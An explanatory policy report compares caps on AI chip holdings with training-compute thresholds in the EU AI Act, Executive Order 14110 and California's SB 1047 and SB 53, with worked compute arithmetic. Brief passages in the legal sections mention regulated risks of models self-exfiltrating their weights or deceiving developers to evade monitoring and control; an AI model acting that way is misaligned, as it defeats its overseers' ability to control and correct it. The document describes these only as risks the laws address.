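# Limits on AI chip holdings compared with training-compute thresholds in AI law

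## What is the difference between limiting chips and limiting training runs?

A training-compute threshold applies to AI models, while a holdings cap applies to the specialised chips used to train them. Training, the process by which a model learns from data, takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and models whose training took more of them have tended to be more capable. Lawmakers who want special rules for the most powerful models need to identify them, preferably before anyone knows exactly what they can do, and in Europe and the United States they have mostly used this count. A threshold attaches legal consequences to a model once the count passes a set number. A holdings cap limits how many chips a person or organisation may have, either by banning larger holdings or by requiring that they be registered and monitored.

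The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its training-compute threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, used 10^26, as do California's frontier-model laws. The best-known proposal to limit chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would make it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored top-end chips of 2024, according to their response to the objection *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's most detailed proposal would also limit training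 runs.

### Operations and operations per second

People in the field use the word "compute" both for hardware and for the amount of work the hardware does, which makes the two kinds of rule easy to confuse. The unit of work is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do. The unit of speed is FLOP/s, or operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares a total in FLOP to the distance a car has travelled.

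*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, the leading AI chip until late 2022, which runs at up to 312 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and two perform the same amount in half a week. A training-compute threshold applies to the total computation used in a training run, while a holdings cap limits how fast the holder can compute. The cap does not limit the total, but it does determine how long it takes to reach a given total.

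### The stages of making and running a model

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. Post-training then adapts it, for example by further training on selected examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference.

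A model's compute total can depend a good deal on which of these stages a rule counts. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They recommended counting pretraining alone. The EU AI Act counts more broadly, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, says newer methods have made it harder to decide what to count, because some rely heavily on computation that looks like inference. Its clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned Go by playing itself. The system used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so leaving out the search would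 shrink the total by a factor of more than 500.

A single inference request takes far less compute than a training run, but all the requests to a model with hundreds of millions of users can together take several orders of magnitude more. A training-compute threshold doesn't count inference, while a cap on chip holdings covers it whether or not the drafters intend it to, because the same chips can be used for both training and inference.

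### The H100 and the H100-equivalent

Most proposals use the H100 as their yardstick. It is a data-centre chip that NVIDIA began shipping in late 2022, with 80 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of up to 700 watts. NVIDIA's standard DGX server holds eight of them. The H100's peak "dense" speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15. NVIDIA's specification lists nearly twice that because it assumes that half of certain numbers are zeros the chip can skip.

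Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data estimates that the H100 and the closely related H200 sold for an average of roughly $25,000 to $31,000 per chip, depending on the year. NVIDIA's chief executive said the company had sold four million of these chips outside China by October 2025. Newer chips have since displaced them, so the H100 now matters mainly as a unit of measurement.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak dense speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total had passed 15 million by the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

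The H100-equivalent is a convenient but rough unit. It is based on specifications, while real performance also depends on things like memory and the links between chips, which Epoch AI took into account in a separate index for inference in November 2026. The choice of 8-bit speed hardly affects the comparison for most chips, because halving the length of the numbers about doubles a chip's speed. It does matter for NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin. From the dense speeds that NVIDIA publishes, one Rubin is worth about four H100s at 16 bits and nearly nine at 8 bits. Under a limit of eight H100-equivalents, a person could own two Rubins by the 16-bit measure and none by the 8-bit one, so a law written in H100-equivalents would have to specify the measure.

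### From chips to a training total

Four quantities connect the hardware to the total. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, gives the relation as

C = N × H × U × L

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, U the share of that peak the chips achieve on average, and L the length of the run in seconds.

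U is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, puts even well-optimised training at 35% to 45%. In his technical notes, Glenn Lockwood lists 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, a large model Meta released in 2024. A reasonable assumption for a run on H100s with 16-bit numbers is 40%.

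Suppose, then, that a developer wants to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days:

- At 40% of 10^15 FLOP/s, each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.
- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.
- Dividing 10^26 by that gives roughly 32,000 chips.

At the prices above, the chips alone would cost between $0.8 billion and $1 billion. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take a tenth as many chips, about 3,200.

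The number of chips needed is inversely proportional to both utilisation and the length of the run. Utilisation of 20% would double the number to 64,000, and 60% would cut it to about 21,000. A 30-day run would need 96,000 chips, and a 180-day run would need 16,000. Erben and colleagues report that leading training runs usually last two to four months, and they think runs longer than a year are unlikely.

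The time needed to reach a training-compute threshold depends heavily on the number of chips used. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak would need almost a thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP. In one year they would perform about 10^23 FLOP, which is in the range the Commission calculates for small models of around a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, an Amazon site used by Anthropic, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If the whole site could work on one job, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four days, even at the H100's 16-bit speed. The largest training run on the same list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

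A training run needs fewer chips if the chips are newer or the calculations use numbers with fewer bits. The table repeats the calculation for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, with chips running at 40% of peak speed. The Rubin figures use NVIDIA's dense speeds. The figures for Blackwell Ultra, the previous generation, use the dense speeds listed by the hardware site Wccftech for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. For 16-bit numbers, they use half the speed advertised for NVIDIA's 72-chip rack.

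| Chip | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32,000 | 16,000 | not offered |
| Blackwell Ultra | 13,000 | 6,400 | 2,100 |
| Rubin | 8,000 | 1,800 | 920 |

The columns for 8-bit and especially 4-bit numbers understate how many chips a run needs, because lower precision raises achieved speed much less than peak speed. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that, in tests on Blackwell chips, 8-bit training ran 1.33 times as fast as 16-bit training, and 4-bit training ran 1.59 times as fast. At those speeds, the same 90-day run would take about 11,000 Blackwell chips with 16-bit numbers and about 7,000 with 4-bit numbers, a much smaller saving than the sixfold drop in the table.

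It is also unclear how soon the largest runs will use 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained with 4-bit numbers on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) came close to matching an 8-bit version. That run used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10^26. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares methods on medium-scale models and leaves larger production runs as an open question. Earlier number formats took three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025).

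The Commission's guidelines count every operation the same, whatever the length of the numbers. A developer who switches to shorter numbers therefore adds to the legal total faster on the same chips. Counting this way makes some sense because, as Erben and colleagues note, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers when both use the same number of FLOP.

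A developer can also estimate total training compute without knowing anything about the chips. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, within about 6% of a more detailed calculation. Meta used 16,384 H100s for that model. At 40% of peak performance, the hardware formula gives a training time of about 68 days.

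### What the law can see

AI chips exist before a training run begins. Companies manufacture and sell them, and they sit in buildings that draw power. An inspector with access can count them and look up their peak speed on a specification sheet, but can't tell from any of this what the chips are used for. The same H100s might train a new model, serve an old one to customers or run a physics simulation.

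The company that holds a chip may also not be the one using it. As of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rented their computing capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), while Google rented out a large part of its own to other firms. A law that caps holdings has to specify whether the holder is the chip's owner, the operator of the building or the customer whose work is running on it.

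A training total measures the computation someone has done, or plans to do, with chips, and the developer knows it first. The developer's records contain the time and utilisation figures needed for the hardware method. They also contain the parameter and token counts needed for the simpler parameter method, and companies often treat these counts as trade secrets. The total also depends on what is counted, such as whether abandoned experiments are included. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for clear standards for measuring and reporting the total. Even with full information, the result is an estimate. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison in which the two methods differed by up to a factor of two.

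They also describe when a developer can know how much compute a training run will use. Three to twelve months before training, while it is still planning the infrastructure, it has only a very uncertain idea. It can estimate the figure confidently between a few days and two weeks before the start, when it commits chips to a final plan. It learns the exact figure at the end of the run, which they consider too late for prevention. They recommend that developers notify regulators when committing the chips. A regulator that counts chips could in principle start much earlier, but it would be measuring capacity rather than the compute planned for a particular model.

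### What a rule can do at its line

A rule on either chips or training runs can attach different consequences to crossing its threshold. The mildest is having to notify the government. The 2023 US executive order mainly required developers above 10^26 operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. A rule can also require developers to do things about the model itself. Above 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act requires notification, model evaluations, work to reduce serious risks, incident reports and cybersecurity. Neither rule prohibited training a model above its threshold.

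Monitoring goes further than notice because an outside body watches what the chips or the developer are doing, instead of relying on the developer to report it. Prohibition makes the activity or possession illegal. The eight-chip proposal combines monitoring and prohibition, since owning more than eight H100s would be illegal unless the owner accepted monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares advocate a ban on research alongside it.

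Lawmakers could attach any of these consequences to either quantity. The 2023 US order also had a rule for large computing clusters, which required only reporting. Heim and Koessler treat this as a separate kind of threshold because it concerns the possession of hardware that can run models as well as train them. MIRI's more detailed proposal would prohibit some training runs. Comparing "10^26 operations" with "eight H100s" therefore mixes differences in what the rules measure with differences in how severe they are. Severity also affects how accurate the measure has to be. Heim and Koessler want training compute to serve as a first filter, with evaluations of the model deciding which precautions it needs, so a harmless model caught by the filter can later be spared further precautions. A prohibition that takes effect at the threshold has no such later step unless its drafters add one.

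## What does the EU AI Act do when a model passes 10^25 operations?

The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose AI model as posing "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider of such a model has extra duties but doesn't need permission to train it. The Act doesn't forbid large training runs or limit how many chips anyone may own.

The main rules are in Articles 51, 52 and 55 and in Annex XIII. The European Commission explained how it interprets them in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

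### Which models the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can become part of many different products. This definition contains no number, but the Commission added one in its guidelines because companies needed a simple check. The Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train a billion-parameter model, and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

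The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose. In the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or play chess. In exceptional cases, a model below 10^23 FLOP can qualify if it is capable enough.

Every provider of a general-purpose model, even one trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

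A "provider" is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever in the world it is based. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. But the Commission considers even an in-house model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies against assuming that unreleased models are out of scope.

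### How a model gets the "systemic risk" label

When a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 classifies models with such capabilities as having systemic risk. A model can also be classified this way if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact.

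Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of it becoming known that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pretraining begins. A provider whose estimate is above 10^25 operations has to notify at that point. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking the total for as long as it develops the model, because later training can push it over the threshold. The notification must give the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

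A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results, and advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training methods. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, since in its view the provider still has to assess and manage the underlying risks.

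The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially. This procedure makes the threshold less rigid than a fixed cutoff.

### Models below the threshold

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can also be classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and training compute. The Commission can use the cost, duration or energy consumption of training as a substitute for training compute.

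A designated provider has the same duties as one whose model exceeds the threshold, starting when the Commission informs it of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties then apply retroactively from when the model first qualified.

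Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### What the provider has to do

Article 55 adds the following duties to those that apply to all general-purpose models:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously.
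- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- Track serious incidents and report them.
- Protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident. It also counts "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control. It considers a model's life to begin when the large pretraining run starts, so a provider has to assess risks during training as well as after release.

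Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that EU authorities have assessed as adequate. According to the European Commission, most relevant providers have signed the code for general-purpose models. Those that haven't signed have to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

These duties could make a large run slower or more expensive, but none of them depends on how much hardware the company has. A company with 100,000 H100s that trains no general-purpose model has no duties under this part of the Act. Chips matter mainly for estimating training compute and as part of the infrastructure that a provider must secure.

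### Which operations count

The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Activity | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other training that improves the model | Yes |
| Generating non-public synthetic data for training | Yes, including discarded data |
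| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model | Yes |
| Training the "parent" model used in distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models for reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data-generation experiments | No |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. By the same logic, the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning should count, although the guidelines don't mention it specifically.

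Distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, is treated more leniently. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on private data from a large one, including the compute needed to generate the data. The small model stays below the threshold even if training the large one took 10^26 FLOP. The treatment is less clear when a company distils its own model, because the Commission also treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model.

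The broad count applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, including those near the 10^23 indicator, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data.

Providers can estimate the total from their chips or from the model's parameters and training data, using the two formulas in the previous section. They may use any other method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A provider could therefore make an acceptable estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, when the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above it.

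The Commission depends on the provider for much of this information. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research service, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs.

### When another company modifies the model

Many European companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with the full set of obligations. The Commission therefore considers a company the provider of a modified model only if the modification changes the model significantly. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of significant change.

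Llama 3.1, for example, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. If a company rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days to train the model further on its own documents, the chips perform about 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. This is less than 3% of the original training compute, so the company does not become a provider.

That much compute is enough to train the model on over 400 billion tokens. To reach one third of the original model's training compute, the company would need about 12,000 H100s for the same month. It would then have to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties, because the original model was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its documentation, copyright policy and data summary would have to cover only the modification.

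If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the example, about 3,200 chips could reach it. For a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, this limit is one-fiftieth of what it would be if the company knew the total. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make the rule much stricter for the companies that modify its models.

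Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third rule applies only to companies that modify another provider's model. When the original provider trains its model further, the Commission adds the new compute to the old total. The same work can therefore have different legal results depending on who does it. Suppose a model has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and further training adds 2 × 10^24. If the original provider does the training, the total passes 10^25 and it has to notify the Commission. If another company does it, the added compute is less than one third of the original, so by this indicator that company would not become a provider.

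The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold. It describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, since companies may later use more compute to modify models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers that placed a model on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

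Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal is the closest the Act comes to prohibiting one of these models, but it limits the model's availability in the EU, not its training.

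The European Commission says its AI Office, which supervises these providers, prefers to start with technical discussions and will use its formal powers if discussions are not enough. The office's capacity is limited. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

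### The dispute over updating the number

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole AI Act. Under Article 51, it "shall" do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but this wording leaves the Commission a lot of room to decide when a change is necessary.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of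 the threshold among the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk.

By April the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold of 10^25 operations. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The EU amended the AI Act in July through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25, and the Commission's website shows no amendments to Articles 51 and 52.

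There is a strong case for raising the 10^25 threshold if its purpose is to identify the most advanced models, which is how the Act defines high-impact capabilities. The Commission says that what counts as most advanced will change as capabilities increase. A fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are well behind the leaders, and their providers will each have to comply or argue for an exception.

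The case for raising the threshold is weaker if the purpose is to cover models that can do serious harm, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a competitor builds a better one. Article 51 mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to update the threshold. Cheaper computing brings more models over the threshold, which favours raising it, but better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations, which favours lowering it. Companies also benefit from a stable threshold because they plan large training runs months in advance.

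## How did the 2023 US order and the California laws use training compute?

US governments have set their training-compute thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and have mostly attached lighter duties than the EU has. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, and California, New York and Illinois later put it into state law. The states drew on the order, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the think tank CSIS. They kept the number but changed the criteria combined with it and the duties of developers who exceed it.

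### Executive Order 14110

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" largely by what it can do. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

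A developer can't check most of this before it has trained and tested the model. The order therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the threshold was 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

The biological threshold was low enough to cover quite small projects. At 40% of peak speed, 32 H100s would pass it in 90 days, and eight would pass it in about a year. A separate threshold for one kind of training data is a simple way to cover small models that might be unusually dangerous, but none of the state laws included one.

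Companies above either threshold had to give the federal government information on an ongoing basis about:

- current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

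The order required companies to report test results but did not require them to run any particular test. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication. The order based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order also had a separate reporting rule for large computing clusters. It did not give the government power to refuse permission for a training run.

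President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, about 15 months after Biden signed it. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Congress had never passed the reporting rules as a law, so Trump could end them without Congress.

### California's first attempt

In August 2024, while the order was still in force, California's lawmakers passed a much more demanding bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). It would have applied to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 operations and for which that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

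SB 1047's cost test would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million, so the bill would have covered it. Below about $1.44 an hour, it costs less than $100 million, and the developer could have gone past 10^26 operations without being covered. Cheaper computing pushes more models past the EU's threshold, but under SB 1047 it would eventually have let developers train larger models without duties.

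Under the bill's separate rule for fine-tuning, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For a model that originally took 10^26 operations, this is close to the European Commission's one-third indicator, but the Californian figure was fixed, while the European one rises with the original model's training compute. Below the Californian figure, the original developer would have remained responsible for many modified copies. Read literally, however, the bill's definition of these copies oddly left out those fine-tuned for less than $10 million.

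The duties followed the life of the model:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. It also had to publish a redacted version of the protocol.
- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from weapons, for example, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
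- From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the state's Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive.
- It had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

SB 1047 came closer to a prohibition than the other American measures discussed here. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or putting it to ordinary use, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing a permit, and the Attorney General could have sued afterwards. Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and 30% for repeat violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those caps would be $10 million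 and $30 million. The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters.

A state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, starting by January 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million test, which would have risen only with inflation. So even if it had lowered the compute thresholds sharply, models that were cheap to train would have stayed outside the law.

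### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One of his main objections was that it regulated models by their size. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

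The objection about small models points to a real gap, which the bill's fixed cost test would have made hard to close. But the gap is a stronger argument for adding rules than for having none. The federal order's biological threshold covered one kind of small model, and the European Commission can designate others case by case. Newsom's veto left both large and small models without the bill's safeguards.

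Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored how a model is used is less convincing for the harms the bill addressed. Whether a system handles sensitive data matters for privacy or discrimination, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant. His objection that the bill put heavy duties on models that might be harmless is stronger, because the bill had no procedure like the EU's for arguing that a model above the threshold is an exception.

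Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols. After the veto he convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its report in June 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed another Wiener bill with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he had evidently not ruled out compute thresholds. The new law required much less of developers, so an imprecise threshold mattered less.

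### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general outputs and be adaptable to many tasks, so a specialised biology model would probably fall outside the law even if its training exceeded that threshold.

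The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and then 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning passes the threshold. The law does not mention synthetic data, which the European Commission counts in many cases. It also has no special rule for companies that modify someone else's model. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model does not seem to become one.

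The California law covers developers that have begun training a model and intend to pass the compute threshold, even if they haven't passed it yet. Developers work out for themselves whether the law applies, and they don't have to tell the state that they have passed the threshold or publish their training compute. In the EU, by contrast, the provider has to notify the Commission and report the model's total training compute.

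All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on using it. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They must also follow the framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and describe the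 extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the public does not see these summaries.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

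Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception to this requirement of harm is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European Commission treats the theft of weights as a serious incident in itself.

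The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty. The amount is modest even for a large company, and well below the EU's maximum fine, which is at least €15 million.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasons for this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. AI is changing so fast that lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is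 a reasonable case for light duties, but it depends on someone being able to check what the companies disclose, and SB 53 gives the state fairly few ways to do that.

### What the legislature dropped

Lawmakers scaled back SB 53 to answer opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final vote. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue line for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. SB 53 also omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down fully, which had been among the earlier bill's most controversial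 parts.

Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, with its first review due by 1 January 2027. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass another law to change the threshold of 10^26 operations.

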